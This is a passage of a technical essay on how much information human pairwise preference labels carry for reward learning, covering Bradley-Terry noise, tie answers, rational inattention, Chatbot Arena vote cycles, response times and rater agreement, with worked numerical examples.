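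Noise limited the accuracy of all the rules. With ten items and 100 comparisons, the median ranking at moderate noise had about 2 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order. At the highest noise, it had about 4 pairs in the wrong order under entropy sampling and 3 under the rule that separates scores. Under entropy sampling at moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips did not change the median. For a labeler who is right 75% of the time, this would cut the information in each answer from 0.189 bits to 0.090. The ranking was probably unaffected because the well-separated items had more than enough comparisons and the closest ones remained hard to order either way.

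### "About equal" answers

A forced choice gives people no way to report that two options seem equally good. Bıyık and colleagues also tested questions with a third answer, "about equal". In their model the person compares the noisy gap with a threshold δ, measured here in units of the temperature, and states a preference only if the gap exceeds it:

P(first) = σ(βΔ − δ), P(second) = σ(−βΔ − δ),

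with "about equal" taking the remaining probability. At δ = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model. At δ = 1 the person calls two identical options about equal 46% of the time.

Whether offering "about equal" as an answer helps depends on what people would do without it. With β = 1, a gap of +3 or −3, and δ = 1, a person answers "about equal" 10% of the time, and 98.0% of their other answers are right, so an answer carries 0.772 bits about which option they value more. In a forced choice, an answer would carry 0.639 bits if they flipped a coin whenever they would have said "about equal", or 0.725 bits if they chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Offering "about equal" can't reduce the information if people would otherwise flip a coin, because the observer could flip that coin too. It can reduce the information when cautious people would otherwise have reported a useful hunch. With δ = 3,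 the person says "about equal" half the time even at a gap of 3, and the information falls to 0.480 bits.

In this model, an "about equal" answer carries no information about which option is better, because it is as likely for a gap of +3 as for a gap of −3. But it does carry information about the size of the gap. If gaps of +3, −3, +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely, a Bradley-Terry choice carries 0.363 bits about the gap, and adding "about equal" as a third answer with δ = 1 raises this to 0.510 bits.

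Forcing a choice can also distort what a reward model learns. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the same tie model and assume that labelers pick at random when forced to break a tie. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels underestimates every gap. At δ = 1, a gap of 3 becomes 2.61, a loss of 13%, while very small gaps shrink by 21%. This uneven shrinkage changes how large one preference appears relative to another. It is more harmful than uniform shrinkage, which would only change the temperature, something a reward model cannot separate from the gaps.

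Close pairs are common in real datasets. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten reward models scored pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, and the average gap between the two responses' scores was near zero for many pairs. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The preferred response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average gap for this pair was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the models. If that spread represents the uncertainty about the gap, another label for the pair would carry about 0.009 bits.

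The evidence that ties improve learning still comes mostly from simulations. Liu and colleagues found that training with the tie model worked better than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, but language models had labelled the ties because few human datasets include them. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding "about equal" as a third answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning. They tested whether the answer itself was informative by rerunning the tasks and discarding every "about equal" response. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks and changed very little in the abstract linear system. The option still helped when the robot wasn't given each user's threshold, but the user study offered only forced choices. Real people may also say "about equal" when a large difference is hard to see.

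The third answer, "about equal", only partly fixes volume removal. At δ = 1, identical options are no longer optimal because "about equal" is more likely than either of the other answers. At δ = 0.69, all three answers would be equally likely, and identical options would again score highest.

### The limits of better questions

At βB = 2, choosing questions well can raise the information in an answer from 0.186 bits, for a pair drawn at random from an even spread of gaps, to the channel capacity of 0.473 bits. Reaching capacity requires a pair whose gap is at one of the two extremes, with both equally likely to the observer, and such pairs become harder to find as the observer learns. Once the observer is 90% sure which option the person prefers, an answer about a pair at the extremes carries 0.185 bits, and a pair that tests a different part of the reward function may be a better choice.

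Choosing different questions cannot raise β, so it can raise the cap only by finding options that are further apart. A robot can often generate more extreme trajectories, but a developer who samples both responses from the same language model may get pairs like the two questions about running.

A method that accounts for human noise also needs a good estimate of it. If a robot assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1, it expects people to be right 95.3% of the time at a gap of 1 and each answer to carry 0.725 bits. People are actually right 73.1% of the time, and each answer carries 0.160 bits. Bıyık and colleagues identify this dependence on the human model as a limitation and suggest learning β together with the weights. To do that, the robot must first fix the scale of the weights.

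## When mistakes reveal how strong a preference is

The most information a comparison can carry rises with β. The person who makes the fewest mistakes is therefore the best one to ask when we want to know which of two options they value more, but not always when we want to know how much more they value it. Someone who values A above B and never errs picks A every time, whether the gap is tiny or huge, so an observer learns no more from a thousand of their answers than from one.

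A person with a finite β does make mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the gap is wide. Suppose they answer the same question 100 times, independently, and pick A 70 times. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

βΔ ≈ ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85,

with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. There is little doubt about which option the person prefers, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of three. If they had picked A all 100 times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the observer could say only, with 95% confidence, that βΔ is at least 3.5.

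For a fixed gap, the Fisher information peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, as it did in the choice of pairs for reward models. If the answers are more or less noisy than that, the observer needs more of them to estimate the gap equally well.

| βΔ | Accuracy | Answers needed for a standard error of 10% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
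| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide, since 22,000 answers would contain one mistake on average. Extra noise helps only on pairs that the person already gets right more than 92% of the time. The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with researchers much less often than that, which suggests that many of their pairs were harder. On those pairs, a more careful labeler would give better information about both the order and the size of the gap.

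Noise can help show how strong a preference is only if the error rate depends on the gap in value between the two options. Bradley-Terry noise enters before the person settles on an answer, so it reverses the answer more often when the gap is small. A faulty form flips answers at the same rate whatever the gap, so it only loses information. Audio engineers use a similar effect in dithering, where they add noise to a recording before rounding it to preserve details smaller than a rounding step.

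### Why the order is not always enough

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example of why the strength of a preference can matter. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. A person who makes no mistakes prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whatever the prize is worth. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10, and we can't tell from the person's answers whether it is.

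Now suppose the person has β = 0.1. They prefer the safe outcome to losing 73% of the time. They prefer winning to the safe outcome 62% of the time if the prize is 5, and 88% of the time if it is 20. If β is the same for both questions, the ratio of the two log-odds equals the ratio of the gaps, so the observer can work out which gap is larger without knowing β.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data and a known β, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step the environment allows. Error-free comparisons never determine the rewards' overall scale. In some environments they leave only the scale open, while in others the rewards could change in any way that preserves their order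 and keeps zero at zero.

People can reveal the relative strength of their preferences without making mistakes if the options involve the right trade-offs. Someone who prefers one large reward to two small ones, but not to three, values the large one at between two and three small ones. Similarly, if someone likes A most and C least, and prefers B for certain to a coin flip between A and C, then B's utility is above the midpoint between A's and C's. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles determine the value of every course of behaviour, except for the choice of zero point and unit. This assumes that people choose gambles by their expected utility.

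### What a single answer adds

Most preference datasets contain one vote per pair, so they don't show how often a person would pick each option. A single vote can still carry information about the size of the gap. Suppose the observer knows that the person prefers A, and thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. At β = 1, the person picks A 73.1% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95.3% of the time if it is 3. A vote for B would raise the probability of the smaller gap from 50% to 85%, but such votes are rare. A vote for A raises the probability of the larger gap only from 50% to 57%. On average, a vote carries 0.072 bits of information about the gap.

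At β = 0.5, a single choice gives 0.035 bits about how strong the preference is, because the person makes many mistakes whether the preference is weak or strong. At β = 2, it gives 0.055 bits, because mistakes are rare. The information peaks at about 0.076 bits near β = 1.2 and tends to zero as β grows.

The result changes if the observer doesn't know the order. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 1, 3, −1 or −3. The information then has two parts, one about which option is better and one about the size of the gap once the order is known.

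| β | About the order (bits) | About the size, given the order (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.072 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.055 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 0.926 | 0.009 | 0.935 |

The total information rises with β for any prior that is symmetric around zero, because both answers stay equally likely and a higher β only reduces the noise. As β goes to infinity, all of the information is about the order of the two options.

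### Asking a less rational teacher

An observer who starts with no idea how the items rank should therefore ask someone accurate, but may later learn more from someone who makes more mistakes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a method for choosing whom to ask. The learner knows each teacher's β. For each pair of items, it calculates how accurate its beliefs would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher for whom this accuracy is highest. If it measures accuracy by log loss, this is the teacher whose answer has the highest mutual information with the reward function.

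In calculations for beliefs that follow a normal distribution, a higher β is better when the distribution is centred on zero. A higher β is also better when the distribution is very wide, because an accurate answer then rules out many possibilities. When the distribution is narrow and off-centre, the learner already knows the order, and the best teacher has a β of about 1 over part of the tested range. This is consistent with maximizing the Fisher information, which gives a best β of about 2.4/μ for a narrow belief around a gap of μ.

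Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward weights as it asks an unlimited number of random questions of teachers with positive, finite β. The proof fails at both extremes. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at infinite β the learner can't distinguish between two sets of weights that put every pair in the same order.

They tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness and spiciness and was either vegan-friendly or not, and the learner had to find the weight of each feature. In each of 100 runs, it asked 100 questions, drawing on 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Choosing teachers by their expected effect on accuracy worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, picking one at random or always asking the teacher with β = 1. The best β fell during training. The learner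 first asked highly rational teachers to learn which restaurants were better, then less rational ones to learn by how much.

But even the teacher with β = 1 would pick the better of two random restaurants well over 90% of the time. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the scores from 1 to 10, so the weighted totals of two restaurants typically differed by about 30. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a developer should prefer careless labelers to careful ones when both make frequent mistakes.

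The learner's accuracy scores also improve when it finds the overall scale of the weights. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of restaurants unchanged, so part of this improvement would not lead to better recommendations. The scale matters when a system must weigh the reward against something else, such as the cost of a meal.

### When perfect rationality carries no information

Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In their proof, a person repeatedly chooses between an action worth θ and one worth nothing, where θ is a whole number from 1 up to some limit. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so their behaviour carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability σ(βθ), which differs for every θ, so knowing the probability is enough to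 identify θ. If θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 64, that gives 6 bits of information. Raising the limit increases this advantage without bound.

The theorem concerns the exact choice probabilities, which an observer could learn only from unlimited choices. At β = 1, one choice provides roughly 0.03 bits of information about θ. To distinguish θ = 63 from θ = 64, the observer would have to rely on mistakes that the person makes less than once in 10²⁷ choices.

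Chan and colleagues also ran experiments with limited data. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated a perfectly rational person and eight kinds of irrational people, including some who were noisy, short-sighted or too optimistic. The observer watched sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the correct model of the person.

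Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that gave the observer more information than perfect rationality, and the advantage grew with longer sequences. With 30 actions, an optimistic person was the most informative, followed by one who misjudged how much control they had and then a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The researchers used the same results to choose the best setting for each kind and to make the comparison, which favours irrational people. Many other settings made the behaviour less informative.

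Most of these people were biased rather than noisy, and a bias can also make behaviour depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into the next lane, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Identifying the weight with certainty would take 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned only 0.006 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, so the observer learned about 1 bit.

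Error-free behaviour is still the best kind to copy if a robot only has to do what the person would do in the same situation. But Chan and colleagues argue that the reward function matters when conditions change. In a case they construct, the robot must know θ to find the best action under new conditions, and it can learn θ by watching a Boltzmann-rational person but not a perfectly rational one.

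Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, reach a similar conclusion for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Earlier methods for learning a perfectly rational follower's preferences could need a number of responses that grows exponentially with the size of the game. With a Boltzmann-rational follower whose β the leader knows, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of leader actions divided by the probability of the follower's rarest response. That probability shrinks as β rises, so a very rational follower is again hard to learn from. In simulated games, learning was slow when β was low and less steady when it was high.

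When the follower keeps giving the same response, one version of the method changes the leader's strategy until the responses vary. In a comparison, intermediate options could also make the answers vary. If A is better than B by six times the temperature, the person picks B only about once in 400 answers. With two intermediate options that split the gap into three equal steps, the person would pick the better option in each step 88% of the time. Adding the three estimates gives the whole gap with about a fifth as many answers in total, if the developer can find such options.

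### What the learner has to know

The estimate of 0.85 from 70 answers out of 100 is in units of the temperature, so the observer needs other evidence about β to convert it to an absolute gap.

The answers also have to come from one person, or from people with the same preferences. If 100 different people each answered once, the same result could mean that 70 of them strongly prefer A and 30 strongly prefer B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this case with an unlimited number of users who each make one Bradley-Terry comparison. With utilities between 0 and 1, any method's average utility can be limited to 92% of the best achievable at β = 1, 39% at β = 5 and 20% at β = 10.

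Less noise makes this worst case worse. When β is large, and noise is therefore low, people with strong and mild preferences vote in almost the same way. When β is small, choice probabilities vary almost linearly with utility gaps, so averaging the votes comes close to averaging the utilities. But this advantage of noise depends on having unlimited answers, because a small β also makes each answer carry very little information.

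In experiments by Chan and colleagues, an observer who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid of squares walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. An observer who identified the right kind of bias but misjudged its strength usually still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

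Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found the same pattern with simulated people who were still learning a task. At β = 2, a learner's changing behaviour could be more informative than a Boltzmann-rational person's steady behaviour, but at β = 10 it was less informative. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was steady, the probability it assigned to the true reward function ended barely above its initial 4%.

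Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that the frequency of mistakes may not measure importance. Almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model would assign similar gaps to both pairs, although the second matters far more. The model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they may instead make fewer when the difference is easy to see.

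If a person made mistakes at the same rate on every pair, that rate would not indicate how strong each preference was. Even if mistakes do vary with the strength of the preference, the estimated strength depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. Suppose someone chooses A over B 70% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The second preference is 5.4 times as strong as the first under the Bradley-Terry model, but 4.4 times as strong if the noise is Gaussian. Occasional random answers particularly distort estimates of strong preferences. Someone who answers at random 2% of the time, perhaps because they did not read the options, would pick the better one only 99% of the time even if their preference were infinitely strong.

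## Limited attention as a source of the noise

The strength of preference we infer from someone's mistakes depends on the shape of the noise, so we need a reason to think that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. Economists have long had two arguments for this. One assumes that people evaluate each option with a random error from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The other, which Duncan Luce gave in 1959, assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, object that the extreme-value distribution has no clear economic or psychological justification. They instead derive the logistic curve by assuming that attending to the options takes effort.

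### Attention as a cost

Their theory, rational inattention, goes back to Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, who studied people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. In Matějka and McKay's version, the person starts out unsure how good each option is and can study the options before choosing. Every nat of uncertainty they remove costs them κ, and they maximise

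expected utility − κ × information processed.

A person can look into anything, in as much detail as they like. Measuring the effort by entropy makes sense if we imagine them asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which takes effort.

Suppose one of two summaries is better by Δ, and the person thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. If they study the summaries until they can pick the better one with probability q, they have processed ln 2 − H(q) nats, with H in nats. Raising q slightly adds utility at the rate Δ and adds cost at the rate κ ln(q/(1 − q)). The cost of extra certainty grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the person always stops short of certainty. They stop where the two rates are equal, at

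ln(q/(1 − q)) = Δ/κ.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1/κ, so the temperature is the utility the person gives up to acquire one nat of information. If Δ is twice κ, the person picks the better summary 88.1% of the time. Compared with guessing, they gain 0.76κ in utility from choosing better and lose 0.33κ to the effort of paying attention.

The person processes 0.473 bits in this example, which is also the capacity of a comparison at βB = 2, so the answer passes on everything they learned. Matějka and McKay prove that this is true in general, because someone for whom processing information takes effort never learns a distinction that would not change their choice. The person's attention therefore limits the information before the answer format does. Asking for a more detailed answer would yield more information only if it also gave the person a reason to look more closely.

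Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving κ, so people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But only the labeler's own stakes matter. A labeler who cares only about a fixed bonus for each correct answer would make mistakes at the same rate whether the gap between the options was wide or narrow, so the mistakes would carry no information about how strong a preference is. In Sims's version, the person has a fixed capacity for information instead of a penalty for each nat they use. The logit formula still holds within one kind of question, but someone already using their full capacity can't attend more closely when the stakes rise, so if every gap doubled, their β would halve and their accuracy would stay the same.

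The logistic shape comes from using entropy to measure the effort of gathering information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other measures of this effort, rational inattention can produce, for a given set of prior beliefs, the choice probabilities of any model that adds random errors to utilities, including Thurstone's model with Gaussian noise. So limited attention can explain why people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but it doesn't settle whether the noise is logistic or Gaussian.

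### What the person expects beforehand

The full formula for any number of options is

P(option i) = pᵢ exp(uᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ/κ),

where uᵢ is the option's utility and pᵢ is how often the person chooses it overall. If all the options look alike before the person studies them, the pᵢ are equal and the formula reduces to Boltzmann-rational choice. Otherwise people lean towards options that looked good from the start. For two options, the log-odds are Δ/κ plus a default tendency, ln(p₁/p₂), which doesn't depend on the actual gap.

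This default can be large. Suppose a labeler believes that the longer response is better 80% of the time, and the gap is always twice κ. Under Matějka and McKay's equations, the labeler picks the longer response 98% of the time when it is better and 53% of the time when it is worse. An observer who ignored the default would conclude from the 53% that the worse response was slightly better. The labeler also studies the responses less, so the answer carries 0.195 bits about which is better, down from 0.473 without the default. If the labeler believed that the longer response was better more than 88.1% of the time, they would pick it without reading either, and the answer would carry no information about quality.

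Prior knowledge also matters when some options are near-copies. Suppose a labeler sees four equally good responses, three of which are copies. Boltzmann-rational choice predicts that they pick the distinct one 25% of the time. A labeler who knows that the three are copies has only two responses to tell apart, and picks the distinct one half the time if the two look equally promising. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's assumption in 1960, and Matějka and McKay show that rational inattention avoids it. Fitting the Boltzmann rule to these choices would overestimate the distinct response's value relative to the copies by 1.1 times the temperature.

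### The argument from maximum entropy

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by maximising the entropy of a person's choices for a given average shortfall ε from the best available reward. They do not describe how people decide. For a given set of options, each ε corresponds to exactly one β.

When the options look alike beforehand, both derivations trade expected reward against the same entropy, and β sets their relative weight. This is because the information a person processes equals the logarithm of the number of options minus the average entropy of their choice given the utilities, so processing less information leaves more entropy in the choice.

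Rational inattention and the maximum-entropy argument make different predictions across questions. Someone with a constant κ has the same β on every pair, whereas the β of someone with a constant ε changes with the utility gap. If a person always gives up 0.1 of utility on average, they pick the better option 90% of the time at a gap of 1 and 96.7% of the time at a gap of 3, which requires β to fall from 2.20 to 1.12. At a gap of 0.2 they choose at random. The maximum-entropy argument therefore justifies the Boltzmann rule for one question at a time, but a reward model trained with a single temperature also needs β to be the same across questions. Rational inattention gives a reason for β to be constant, as long as κ is the same on every pair.

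### Close pairs and hidden differences

Attention probably doesn't cost the same on every pair. Checking whether a response is in the right language takes a second, while checking a legal citation may take an hour. Xing lets both the price of attention and the default vary from question to question, so that

log-odds of the first option = η + βΔ,

with a separate η and β for each pair. Here η covers position, format and anything else that catches the eye, as well as the person's expectations. Xing presents the equation as motivated by rational inattention, since Matějka and McKay's result covers only part of what goes into η.

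A nearly even split of votes can arise in two ways. Suppose the responses in one pair differ in value by 0.2 and the labeler reads both carefully, with β = 1. In a second pair, one response contains a false claim that makes it worse by 2, but the text is so fluent and the claim so hard to check that β is 0.1. The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases. The labeler picks the better response 55% of the time, each vote carries 0.007 bits about which is better, and a Bradley-Terry reward model gives both pairs the same small gap. But the labeler's mistakes reduce utility by an average of 0.09 per choice on the first pair and 0.90 on the second.

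Xing argues that the pairs with hidden differences matter most for alignment, because subtle misbehaviour is hard to see. Collecting more votes could help, but if raters' errors are independent and they have no default, a majority vote would need about 270 votes to find the better response 95% of the time. If pointing out the false claim raised β to 1, three votes would be enough. If raters default to fluent text, the majority could favour the wrong response even with unlimited votes.

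### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Differences in attention can also make a ranking wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, items A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. People can easily see that B is better than C, but the other two differences are hard to see. The example has one free scale, which is 0.4 in the table. The last column shows the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model when people compare each pair equally often.

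| Pair | True gap | β | Votes for the better item | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's log-odds against C must equal A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C. From the votes, that sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but A's log-odds against C are only 0.4. No set of scores can match all three results, so the best fit raises B's score to account for its easy win over C.

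More votes in the same proportions would not help, because these are the results with unlimited data. But the model would rank A first if people compared A with B more than 1.43 times as often as each of the other pairs. The mix of pairs matters because Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this without relying on any theory of attention. When no scores fit every pair, the developer's choice of pairs therefore affects which errors the model makes.

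A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. Unlimited votes on a pair determine only its log-odds ℓ. For any rewards and any β for each pair, setting η = ℓ − βΔ reproduces every vote share exactly, so the votes are compatible with every possible ranking. If we rule out defaults, the majorities fix the order in this example, but not the sizes of the gaps. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0, with β = 0.004 for both of A's comparisons, fit the table's votes as well as 2, 1 and 0 do.

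Xing's proof leaves η and β free on every pair, but a developer can often constrain them. If labelers favour whichever response comes first, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the effect. This doesn't work for a preference for long responses, because a response has the same length in either position. To detect a hidden difference, the developer could show labelers the relevant evidence and check whether their votes change. Both remedies change what labelers see, which is consistent with Xing's result that existing votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults.

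### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention differs between pairs, real votes should contain mismatches like the one between A, B and C. Xing looked for them in 57,477 votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models linked by these pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

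The analysis splits the observed log-odds into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Sampling error alone also creates cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed level (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.007.

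The misfit is real but small. In the three-item example, the cyclic share is 31%. In the Arena data, using the best scores in place of the observed vote shares loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for sampling error. No single cycle stood out, and Xing doesn't show that the fitted scores put any two models in the wrong order.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. Lowering the minimum to 50 votes per pair gave p = 0.046, and raising it to 200 gave 0.008 again. But when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, p rose to 0.06, and it rose further when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that many uninformative votes diluted the cycles.

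Even a clear cycle could have a cause other than limited attention. The votes combine many people and many prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, and different pairs of models received different prompts, the combined votes could form cycles even if every voter was fully attentive. Xing acknowledges that aggregation could explain the result, and that the website chose which models to compare. The test is therefore good evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence about why a single score fails.

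### Response time as a second output

The time a person takes to answer a question can carry information that the answer lacks. Xing studied this in the experiment with rotated bars, where the experimenters also timed each judgement. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was greatest.

| Output | Information about which bar was closer (bits) | Information about the size of the gap (bits) |
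|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| Response time | not reported | 0.035 |

The answer carries almost no information about the size of the gap because the design was symmetric, so a person was equally likely to name either bar at every size. The comparison therefore favours response time. An observer who knew which bar was closer could learn about the size from whether the answer was correct. A single answer would then carry about 0.05 bits about the size, at the pooled slope and with gaps of one, two and three steps equally common. Response time is most useful when the order is unknown, as it usually is when a developer collects one vote per pair.

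It is less clear whether response time can distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden differences, as Xing hopes. All the gaps in this experiment were visible. If a false claim is hard to find, a careful labeler may take as long as they would on two responses of equal value, while a labeler who never suspects a problem may answer quickly, as if the choice were obvious. Either way, the time would reflect how strong the difference seemed to the labeler, which also determines the vote.

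Judging the angle of the bars also differs from stating a preference because it has a right answer. It requires no reading either, whereas labelers comparing two long responses spend much of their time reading them. We therefore can't use the 0.035 bits to estimate how much information response times would add to preference data. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record these times and could release them.

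The experimenters also tracked where people looked. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about 80% of the effect of a one-step gap. Xing interprets this as the kind of default that η describes, and cites a 2010 study by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel that found a similar gaze bias in simple choices based on value. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

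### Whether more labels can overcome the limit

Cao models a person as two channels in sequence, the first from their values to an internal judgement and the second from that judgement to their feedback. Limited attention narrows the first channel, and a coarse answer format narrows the second. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about the values than the narrower channel allows. Cao expects this to be the first, cognitive channel in most cases.

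The bound itself comes from a task with M possible values, each of which calls for a different action. If any wrong action counts as a complete failure, and C is the limit in bits, then

probability of failure ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula because Cao's learner acts on a single piece of feedback. This is a reasonable model of an assistant that has to act on a single instruction from a stranger. Cao concludes that more labels can't lower the floor, but whether that holds for a dataset depends on what the labels have in common.

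Cao is right about the floor if every label concerns a new and unrelated preference. The learner can use earlier labels to learn how people tend to answer, but not what the preference is in the next case. Cao assumes this in the analysis of training data, where each of the m labels has its own independent target. That analysis also allows the dataset to carry up to m times as much information as one label. When the labels concern the same preference and the person judges afresh each time, all of this information can help identify that one preference, so enough labels remove the floor.

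Cao's claim holds again if the person makes one judgement and then repeats it. Suppose that five times in six, someone correctly judges which of two summaries they would value more on reflection, and that they report their judgement accurately seven times in eight. Each answer then has a 75% chance of being right.

| Answers about one pair | Most information available (bits) | Lowest possible error rate |
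|---|---|---|
| One | 0.189 | 25% |
| Unlimited, with a fresh judgement each time | 1 | 0% |
| Unlimited, all reporting one judgement | 0.350 | 16.7% |

Repeating the question removes the reporting errors and leaves the errors of judgement. Real labelers probably make both kinds. Someone who skimmed a paragraph may read it properly the next time, but someone who doesn't know that a citation is fake will miss it every time. Asking other people helps if they make different mistakes, though it also brings in their different tastes. The same problem affects reward models on a larger scale, because a labeler who always overvalues fluency makes a similar error on thousands of pairs.

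Asking the same person twice can't show which case applies. The labeler who keeps reporting one judgement would agree with themselves 78% of the time, and so would a labeler who judges afresh each time and is right 87.5% of the time. An estimate based on repeated answers would therefore put the first labeler's accuracy at 87.5%, although only 75% of their answers are right.

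## How inconsistent raters are, measured in bits

With a few assumptions, a developer can estimate a range for the information in each answer from how often two answers to the same question agree. The two answers can come from two people or from one person asked twice. The developer uses agreement because nobody can check a labeler's accuracy directly, since only the labeler knows which response they prefer.

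### From agreement to bits

Suppose two raters prefer the same response in every pair, and each names it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed 73% of the time. That implies an accuracy of 83.9%, so each answer carries 1 − H(0.839) = 0.36 bits.

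This calculation treats every pair as equally hard. At the other extreme, the raters are always right on some pairs and flip a coin on the rest. They agree on all the easy pairs and half the others, so an agreement rate of a = 73% means that 46% of the pairs are easy. An easy pair yields one bit and a coin flip yields none, so the average is 2a − 1 = 0.46 bits per pair.

Any other mix of difficulties gives a figure between these two. Let x = (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain answer. The raters agree on a pair with probability (1 + x)/2, so the overall agreement rate fixes the average of x at 2a − 1. The information in an answer is

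1 − H(p) = (x/2 + x²/12 + x³/30 + …)/ln 2 bits.

This is a convex function of x, so for a given average of x, the average information rises as x varies more between pairs. It is lowest when x is the same for every pair and highest when x is always 0 or 1.

The range of 0.36 to 0.46 bits assumes that raters share preferences, err independently and are equally accurate on any given pair. It also assumes that the observer starts with even odds on every pair, and either knows how hard each pair is or counts information about how much better one response is as well as which one is better. An observer who only wants to know which response is better, and can't tell easy pairs from hard ones, may learn much less. If raters are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, their average accuracy is 73%, and each answer gives this observer only 0.16 bits about which response is better.

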